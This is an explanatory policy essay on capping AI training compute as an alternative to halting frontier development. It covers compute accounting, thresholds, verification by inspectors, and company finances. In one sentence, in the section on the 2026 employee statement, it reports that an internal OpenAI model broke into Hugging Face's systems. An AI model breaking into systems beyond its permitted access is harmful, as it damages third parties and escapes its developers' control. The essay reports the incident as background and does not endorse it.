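# Capping the size of AI training runs instead of halting frontier AI development

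## What a halt would stop and what a cap would leave running

A cap on AI training runs forbids training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. It is one way that governments, or companies acting together, could restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The mildest cap would set the limit at the size of the largest run so far. Developers could not train anything larger, but they could still train models up to that size, run experiments, improve their existing models and sell access to them. A halt would stop the training of frontier models altogether.

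Writers use "pause", "halt" and "cap" loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls its scheme a "Pause Button", although the scheme would stop only training beyond a set amount of computation. The differences are easier to see once one knows what the computation behind a frontier model is used for.

### How a frontier model comes about

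Before starting an expensive training run for a frontier model, researchers train many smaller models, or train a large one briefly, to learn which designs, data and settings to use. They also use existing models to write synthetic data for training later ones, and they do basic research that never turns into a product. The computing power used for all this work is called experimental compute.

The final training run comes next and produces the model that a company releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the algorithm reinforces whatever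 led to a good score. A company can repeat post-training on a model that has been on sale for months.

Inference means running a finished model, whose parameters no longer change. Companies use it to answer customers' requests, which brings in revenue. They also run models for their own staff, and some of that internal work is AI research.

The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (The similar term FLOPS means operations per second and describes the speed of hardware.) Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week for a run of 10²² FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of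 Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At the same speed, those chips would need almost two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most of the computing used for AI research and development goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate is based on press reports and Epoch AI's own cost calculations, and it covers one company in one year. Epoch AI has since noted the same pattern at other AI companies.

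A cap applies to each training run separately, so a cap at the size of GPT-4.5 would have allowed OpenAI's later model, GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but the total used to develop it, including experiments, was probably higher, since OpenAI's research computing budget was on course to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

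A newer model can manage with a smaller run partly because of gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given quantity of training compute yields. It rises as researchers find better designs, training methods and data. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, can therefore grow even when the runs do not. If the threefold trend continued for two years under a cap, a run at the limit would match one that takes nine times as many operations with today's methods.

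### Four regimes

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three powers a government might need: to restrict training, post-training and inference. Combining them in different ways and at different strengths gives four regimes.

| Activity | Full stop | Training halt | Scale cap at today's level | Cap far below today's level |
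|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving existing frontier models to customers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training existing frontier models | No | No | Yes, within the cap | Only in small amounts |
| Experiments towards new frontier models | No | No | Yes, each within the cap | No |
| A new model from a run as large as today's largest | No | No | Yes | No |
| A new model from a run larger than today's largest | No | No | No | No |

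Only the full stop takes products away from customers. Under a training halt, a company can keep selling its existing products but cannot improve or replace them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) mentions one simple way to enforce a training halt, by making companies devote all their computing to outside customers.

A cap set at the size of today's largest training runs would forbid nothing that anyone had already done when it took effect. No product would disappear, and no research team would have to stop work. All of the cap's drawbacks and benefits would come from preventing the larger models that companies would otherwise have trained.

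The last column of the table follows the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Existing models above the limit would stay in use, though developers could modify them only lightly. The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, but allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical technology. For a frontier company, this "cap" is much closer to a training halt than to a cap at today's level, because the company could keep selling its old models but couldn't train new frontier models to replace them.

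A training halt or a cap of either kind would do little about a model that is already dangerous. Barnett and colleagues argue that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to control inference, and limits on training matter less. Anyone who prefers one of the milder regimes to a full stop is therefore betting that the models now in use are safe enough to keep running.

### From the 2023 open letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

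The best-known call for a pause took the form of a cap. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It said that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and that work on making existing systems safer and more accurate should continue. It also endorsed OpenAI's remark that leading developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

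However, "more powerful than GPT-4" is a limit on capability, which is difficult to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues say they too would rather limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Developers can estimate compute in advance, which is a large part of its appeal to people who draft rules.

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in *Taking control* (2023) that the United States and the United Kingdom should adopt national compute caps at once and that a global cap should follow by treaty. Miotti then drafted that treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The draft caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and imposes safety regulation on systems above 10²¹ FLOP. It also requires a review conference at least once a year, because Miotti expected better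 algorithms to make the cap too generous over time.

Miotti's draft is much stricter than a limit on training. Its signatory states would have to prohibit the deployment, possession and use of systems above a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as their development. MIRI's researchers chose the same ceiling two years later, when the largest training runs exceeded it by more, but they exempted existing models. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, and Miotti's draft would have made all of them illegal to use. MIRI's researchers exempted these models partly because developers have published the parameters of many of them, and nobody can recall those parameters.

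The most recent step came from inside the companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a cap, and they seem to disagree about what the tools would be for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent, while another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping".

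The worry behind the statement had also changed since the 2023 letter, which was about ever-larger models. The employees wrote about the automation of AI research, the prospect that AI systems will improve AI systems. A scale cap restricts neither the inference nor the experimental compute that this research runs on. The statement appeared shortly after news that an internal OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cap on the size of future runs would not have taken that model out of use, because it already existed.

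### What would decide for or against a cap

One open question about the scale cap is whether the costs of a halt would push governments or companies towards a cap if they decide to restrain frontier AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and a company with such obligations will presumably favour whichever restriction leaves the most computers earning money. A full stop would cut off revenue from frontier models at once, but a training halt would let the same computers serve customers. The economic advantage of a cap over a training halt is therefore that companies could keep improving their products, and the value of that depends on how quickly existing models lose their appeal. Cost need not settle the matter. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial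 markets, but they defend it on the ground that cheaper plans would fail.

A cap might only delay dangerous capabilities rather than prevent them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a limit on training compute "will not pause AI development", even if it is below the size of current runs, because data and algorithms keep improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, calculates how many of them developers could have found under various compute limits, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, MIRI's researchers added a ban on research to their limit on compute.

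But Scher and colleagues also hold that recent advances came mainly from the growth of computing. If that is right, a cap would remove the largest single source of progress, and the delay could be long enough to be worthwhile. Even then, as *The Closing Window* (2026) states, a training threshold works only as long as the models that developers can train below it remain non-dangerous. Nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge and give as a reason to set the limit low. A cap at today's level relies on there still being a gap between today's models and dangerous ones, and better algorithms would narrow that gap each year.

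## How a cap would be set, counted and checked

Capping training runs at the size of today's largest requires knowing how large that run was. The obvious source is Epoch AI's public database of AI models, which in September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth has slowed, or someone has done a larger run without publishing its size.

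### Where to put the limit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a training run that a company keeps secret. Epoch AI prefers to calculate it from the model's parameters and data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where a company publishes neither, Epoch AI infers the figure from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose training compute was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because part of their performance comes from extra computing at the time of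 use. Its 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest figure on the list is for Grok 3, another xAI model, and is based partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Grok 3 may rank first partly because xAI discloses more about its hardware than other companies do.

Outsiders can only guess how much compute was used to train the closed models of 2026. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates one run at 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and thinks it probably produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. He infers this from the hardware companies have and how fast it can run large models, so the estimate is no basis for a law. But if he is right, a cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would be less than half the size of the largest run, and Anthropic could not train a replacement for Mythos 5 at the same scale. A government that wanted a cap at today's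 level would first have to make companies declare the size of their largest runs, in confidence if necessary.

Even an accurate figure would match only the leading developer's training runs. MIRI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, so under a cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, DeepSeek could still scale up more than a hundredfold.

MIRI's draft agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used in Grok 4's run, and post-training at 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept monitoring, but could do smaller runs freely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits are so low.

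The main reason for a low cap is uncertainty about how large a dangerous run would have to be. Companies use formulas called scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from that of small ones. These formulas forecast how well a model will predict text, which nobody can reliably translate into dangerous abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed. MIRI's researchers add that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, since companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The researchers also expected algorithms to improve during the one or two years before their agreement came into force. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

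They admit that a limit set too low would mean losing a great deal of value, and that small runs are harder to detect than large ones.

The argument for a higher limit is that developers have already made runs of around 5×10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so there is little reason to forbid more runs of that size. This has some force, particularly since MIRI does not regard today's frontier models as dangerous in the relevant sense. But those runs used the methods of 2025, and nobody has tried the same amount of computing with the methods of 2028, which would produce a stronger model. The argument therefore supports a limit on effective compute, which no instrument on a chip can measure. MIRI's researchers address this with their proposed ban on research, which inspectors would enforce by letting monitored runs use only listed algorithms that existed before the agreement. Without such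 a list, a cap would have to come down over time to hold capability steady.

### What counts towards the limit

If a government capped training runs at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, developers would need to know how to count the compute in a run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for this. The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025), which accompany the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It places extra duties on the developer of such a model but does not forbid the run.

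The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak they achieve on average. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s. If the chips average half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 6.5×10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly four months.

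The other way starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5×10²² FLOP.

Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. That is accurate enough to decide who has to file a report, but loose for a ban. A run that a developer honestly reports at 4×10²⁶ FLOP could have used 5.2×10²⁶. A cap would need a tighter margin, or developers would have to stay well below the limit.

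In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and leaves out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. The Commission does the same. The Forum also leaves out versions of a model that the developer discards, and the Commission exempts exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it.

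The hard part is deciding how to count computing that improves a model but isn't part of its main run. Suppose a developer spends 3×10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training and 1.5×10²⁶ on reinforcement learning. It also spends 2×10²⁶ on a stronger "teacher" model and trains the new model on the teacher's outputs, a method called distillation. Under a cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the new model is legal if the teacher's computing is excluded, because the total is 4.5×10²⁶, but illegal if it is included, because the total is then 6.5×10²⁶. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) contains the broadest counting rule, which includes every computation that could have affected the finished model.

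| Counting rule | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 3×10²⁶ | Passes |
| Pre-training plus post-training | 4.5×10²⁶ | Passes |
| European Commission, if the 2×10²⁶ went into training the teacher | 4.5×10²⁶ | Passes |
| European Commission, if the teacher used the 2×10²⁶ to write unpublished training data | 6.5×10²⁶ | Fails |
| *Keep the Future Human* | At least 6.5×10²⁶ | Fails |

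The two middle results come from a distinction in the European Commission's rules. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model, but they must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including any samples they discard. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would let our developer bring its model back under the cap by publishing the teacher's output.

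Counting everything would close such gaps, but the total might never stop growing. The web now contains a lot of text from AI models, so the total for almost any new model would include some of the computing behind older ones. Leaving out the teacher's training seems tolerable if the teacher had to obey the cap as well. Developers could still use a teacher to get more capability out of a legal run, but they could not train a giant teacher and count only the small student. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends a similar compromise, which is to count all computing that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies.

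Reinforcement learning needs its own counting rules because a second model often scores the attempts of the model being trained. The Commission exempts the compute used to train this scoring model, but not the compute used to run it. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the Commission's hardware method and adds a separate block for the 32 chips that only scored answers.

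A government has to count the compute in past training runs by the same rule it applies to new ones. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission's rules count. If xAI used a lot of compute to generate data for Grok 4, the model could exceed a cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP under those rules.

In an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI also makes the more basic objection that total training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. It was a reasonable guide when the EU drafted the AI Act and pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total. Now an operation in reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one in pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into the much stronger o1 with less than a tenth more compute. Tools such as a web browser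 or a coding environment also make a model more capable after training ends, and a count of training operations would not include them.

The essay still finds uses for compute thresholds. The amount of computing used in training is predictable, can be audited afterward and can be compared between companies, so a threshold can help identify which models deserve scrutiny. Erben and colleagues would likewise use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Errors are much more serious when the threshold is a cap. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap would prevent the developer from training the model at all. If a dangerous model stays below a reporting threshold, regulators can still examine it on other grounds, but a government that relies on a cap alone would have no other safeguard in place.

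### Runs, lineages and developers

A cap has to count all the training that went into a model's parameters, including earlier runs. If it counted each run separately, it would achieve very little, because a developer could train a model with 4×10²⁶ FLOP and then start another run of the same size from the finished parameters. The Commission's rules already require a developer that builds on existing parameters to count the computing that produced them.

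A lineage limit could prevent developers from fixing their largest existing models. If the cap equalled the size of Grok 4's run, xAI would have no allowance left for Grok 4 when the cap began, and could not retrain it even to correct a dangerous fault. MIRI's agreement avoids this by allowing further post-training of existing models up to 10²³ FLOP. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 instead treated a model as new if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3×10²⁵ FLOP. A cap at today's level could include a small separate allowance for existing models, but its size would need to be set carefully because post-training is so effective.

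Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates, especially at OpenAI, make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one. This matters less under a lineage limit, because the count continues whatever the company calls the result.

A limit on each developer would restrict far more than a limit on each lineage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that research and development used roughly half of its computing that year. Half of those chips, at half their peak speed, could complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP about every two weeks. A lineage limit would let OpenAI do that all year, as long as each model stayed under the cap. If OpenAI could use only 5×10²⁶ FLOP a year for all its training, most of its experiments would have to stop. Inspectors would not have to work out which operations belonged to which model, but the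 policy would be much closer to a training halt. The lineage is the better unit for a cap that aims only to prevent larger models.

### How inspectors would check

A full stop is the easiest rule to check at a known data centre. *The Closing Window* describes how states could power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The inspectors would not need to see any code or work out what a chip was calculating. But this is a last resort, because chips without power cannot serve customers.

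Under a training halt the chips stay on, so inspectors have to distinguish training from inference. A cap also requires them to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder. At any given moment, a run that will reach 6×10²⁶ FLOP looks just like one that will stop at 4×10²⁶. The two differ only in total compute, so inspectors have to track each run's compute for months and know which earlier model it started from. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

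All of these regimes depend on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could begin by visiting each data centre to count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors could in principle also verify a chip's location remotely, by timing its responses to servers around the world, but the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

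Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, is the method that fits a cap best. A data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and inspectors test whether the register is accurate, for example by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A cap at today's level could work with much rougher chip records than MIRI's agreement. Suppose inspectors cannot account for 5 per cent of a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025. At half their peak speed, those chips would need more than four months for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, but less than seven hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Under MIRI's limit, however, inspectors could suspect any large training run as soon as they saw it, while under the higher cap a forbidden run could pass as a legal one until it was nearly over.

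Re-running work would also require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could learn something from outside the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now because they show who used which chips and for how long. Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work, and it does not show how large a run will become. Power meters can show that a big cluster is running, but not whether it is training AI or, say, simulating the climate.

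Another option is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could still generate text for customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. If a company under a cap divided its customer-serving chips this way, inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

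The ideal tool would be a chip that counts its own operations and resists tampering. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He finds that, of the mechanisms he lists, the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The compute rules that the EU and the United States have adopted so far rely on companies' own figures.

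Much of the work could be done with documents and people instead. Under *Article IV* of MIRI's agreement, in the text published by If Anyone Builds It, a developer would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting a monitored run. An international agency would then have 30 days to respond, or longer if it asked for more time. It could request checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and order a pause if it had concerns. The same procedure could be used with a much higher cap, and the agency would not have many runs to review. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, though it counted only publicly announced models whose compute it could estimate.

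Inspectors could calculate a run's total compute from the chip records, calculate it again from the code and checkpoints, and investigate if the two figures differed. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, who might know about unregistered runs. Training spread over many small sites would make all of these checks less reliable.

Whether these methods are good enough depends on who has to trust whom. A government that capped only the companies on its own territory could start in 2026 with declarations, cloud records and audits, backed by penalties for false reports. Two rival states could not rely on each other's paperwork. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace the missing technology, but each side would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres for as long as the cap lasted.

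## What a halt costs and how much of that a cap saves

A pause is expensive mainly because of the same data centres that inspectors would have to watch. AI companies have agreed years in advance to pay for them, in many cases whether they use them or not. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by the time it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than the company's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

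### A monthly ledger

For one company in one month, the cost of a restriction is:

net cost = revenue lost + committed costs that buy nothing − spending avoided

The middle term covers research costs that the company must keep paying even though the rule forbids the research. It leaves out the chips that served customers, because the lost revenue already includes their value. Spending avoided means costs that end when the sales do, such as commissions to cloud companies that resell a model. The sum omits any research spending the company manages to cancel, because the company loses the research but keeps the money. It counts research at cost, which probably understates its value, because companies expect research to earn more than they spend on it.

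Data-centre leases are the largest committed cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* examines nine of Anthropic's computing deals and finds that Anthropic can leave most of them only if the supplier fails to deliver. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, which would save about $3.1 billion a month from mid-2027. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of the $630 billion in contracts is non-cancellable. Reuters reported about 80 per cent for an earlier draft of the filing, which had a lower total.

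Electricity costs little by comparison. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs less than 6 cents an hour, while Epoch AI assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Switching off a rented chip therefore saves only a few per cent of its cost, and the saving may go to the chip's owner. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic has also promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It would not get that money back in a pause.

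Debt is less of a burden on Anthropic than its accounts suggest. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, which took no cash out of the company. The firms that supply computing do much of the industry's borrowing, and their lenders count on AI companies to keep paying rent.

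Chip depreciation is a separate cost only for chips that a company owns, because rent already includes it. An H100 bought at the 2025 price of about $31,000 loses around $520 of value a month over an assumed life of five years, whether or not it is used. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods in the first half of 2026, but Tully reports that it has started to buy chips for data centres that others run, so its depreciation costs will grow.

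Salary figures are harder to find. Subtracting the costs of serving, selling and estimated research computing from Anthropic's first-half expenses leaves at most about $5.5 billion, or $900 million a month, for staff, stock pay and everything else. A company that expects to resume training can't save much of this, because it would need the same researchers afterwards.

### The two companies' accounts

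OpenAI and Anthropic would enter a pause in very different condition.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result without stock pay | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.9 billion |
| Operating result with stock pay | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |
| Computing | About $50 billion committed for 2026 | $8.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026 |
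| Latest cash flow | $2.5 billion burned in the first half of 2025 | $3.9 billion generated by operations in the first half of 2026 |

Anthropic's figures come mostly from its share prospectus. Auditors do not normally audit figures for part of a year, but a company that misstates them in a prospectus risks being sued. The figure for profit before stock pay and some other items is less certain, because it is calculated from an 11 per cent margin that Bloomberg reported and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats.

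The figures for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and loss come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The $2.6 billion figure for stock pay comes from unnamed sources, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's story. The Chinese article also warns that an operating loss is not the same as cash burned. The cash figure in the table is more than a year old and comes from *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg.

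OpenAI's announcements of "annualized" revenue deserve more caution than any of these. In October 2026 the company reported about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

The best figures for OpenAI come from its leaked audited accounts for 2025, which Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published first and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion of its $34 billion total on research and development and $7.5 billion on the cost of revenue, which includes serving customers, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. Customers paid OpenAI $13.07 billion, less than it spent on research and development.

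A full halt would therefore hurt OpenAI much sooner than Anthropic. OpenAI raised $11 billion from investors in November, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. That is about what it lost in a single quarter with all its products on sale. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised roughly another $105 billion. If it lost all its revenue and kept paying all its bills, this money would last two to three years, depending on how quickly the annual cost of its computing contracts grows towards the $103 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest.

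### How research computing divides

Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 is rough. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and booked $1 billion for research, a cost that it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s working for 90 to 165 days. The run would have cost about $130 million at the low ends of these ranges and $1.50 per chip-hour, or about $1.2 billion at the high ends and $3 per chip-hour.

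The leaked accounts allow a partial check. They show total research and development costs of $7.81 billion for 2024, enough to cover $5 billion of computing as well as salaries, but they do not separate final runs from experiments.

Two Chinese companies have since published enough data to repeat this estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the research computing costs in the share prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai with estimates of what their released models cost to train. Final runs made up 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Without one video model, MiniMax's share would be close to 12 per cent. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

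None of this covers a leading company in 2026. Anthropic's prospectus does not separate training from other research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the field's biggest unknowns.

Still, a cap at today's level would disturb little current spending, even if final runs really made up a third of research computing, because it would only prevent runs from growing. Suppose a company spends $500 million a month on research computing, including $50 million on final runs, and had planned to double both by making its runs larger. Under the cap, it would have $50 million a month of chips to reassign, or 5 per cent of the enlarged budget. It could use them for a second run of the old size. Some experiments would also become unnecessary because they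 serve to prepare for larger runs, but nobody has published how much experimental work serves that purpose.

### One company under four regimes

An invented company earns $1,000 million a month from its models. It pays $150 million in commissions, $300 million for computing to serve customers, $500 million for research computing and $100 million for research staff. It must keep all its chips and researchers. Electricity costs are small enough to ignore. The low cap allows a tenth of the research, on specialised systems, to continue. The table shows the first month, before customers react, in millions of dollars.

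| Regime | Revenue lost | Committed costs that buy nothing | Spending avoided | Net cost | Net cost if freed research chips earn half their rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Training halt | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 350 |
| Cap far below today's level | 0 | 540 | 0 | 540 | 315 |
| Scale cap at today's level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap is the cheapest option, but most of the saving comes from keeping products on sale, which a training halt also does. A claim that the cap is the affordable alternative to "a pause" therefore needs to specify whether that pause would stop sales or only training.

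A training halt looks even milder when measured by the company's cash flow. Before any restriction, the company loses $50 million a month. A full stop raises that loss to $900 million, but a training halt leaves it unchanged because the company pays the same bills and sells the same products. If the freed chips earn back half their rent, the company could make a profit of $200 million a month, at least until its products age.

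The cap's remaining advantage is the value of continued research. Under a cap, a company can keep using its research chips for the work it rented them to do, and its researchers have a reason to stay. If a halt covered every company in a country, researchers could not do the same job at a domestic competitor, but they could go abroad or change fields. A company that lost them would struggle to restart.

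The third part is the loss of new products, which is nothing in the first month but may exceed all the other losses after two years. Idle chips are most expensive at the start of a halt, and that cost falls as contracts expire, while the loss from ageing products grows. Compared with a halt of a few months, a cap mainly saves the cost of idle chips and staff. Compared with a long halt, the saving depends on how much a company could improve its models without larger runs.

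### Could customers use the freed chips?

The last column of the table assumes that research chips can be switched to work that earns revenue. This is not very difficult technically. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips working together, but *The Closing Window* notes that a few are enough to run it.

Moving research chips to paid service would be a problem because there are so many of them. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, up to $640 million on free use, and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Moving all the research chips to paid service would multiply its paid capacity by about 3.5.

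There is good evidence of unmet demand for computing. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds its available computing, and the company sometimes pays more for extra capacity at short notice. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Owners of spare chips have also been able to rent them out. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

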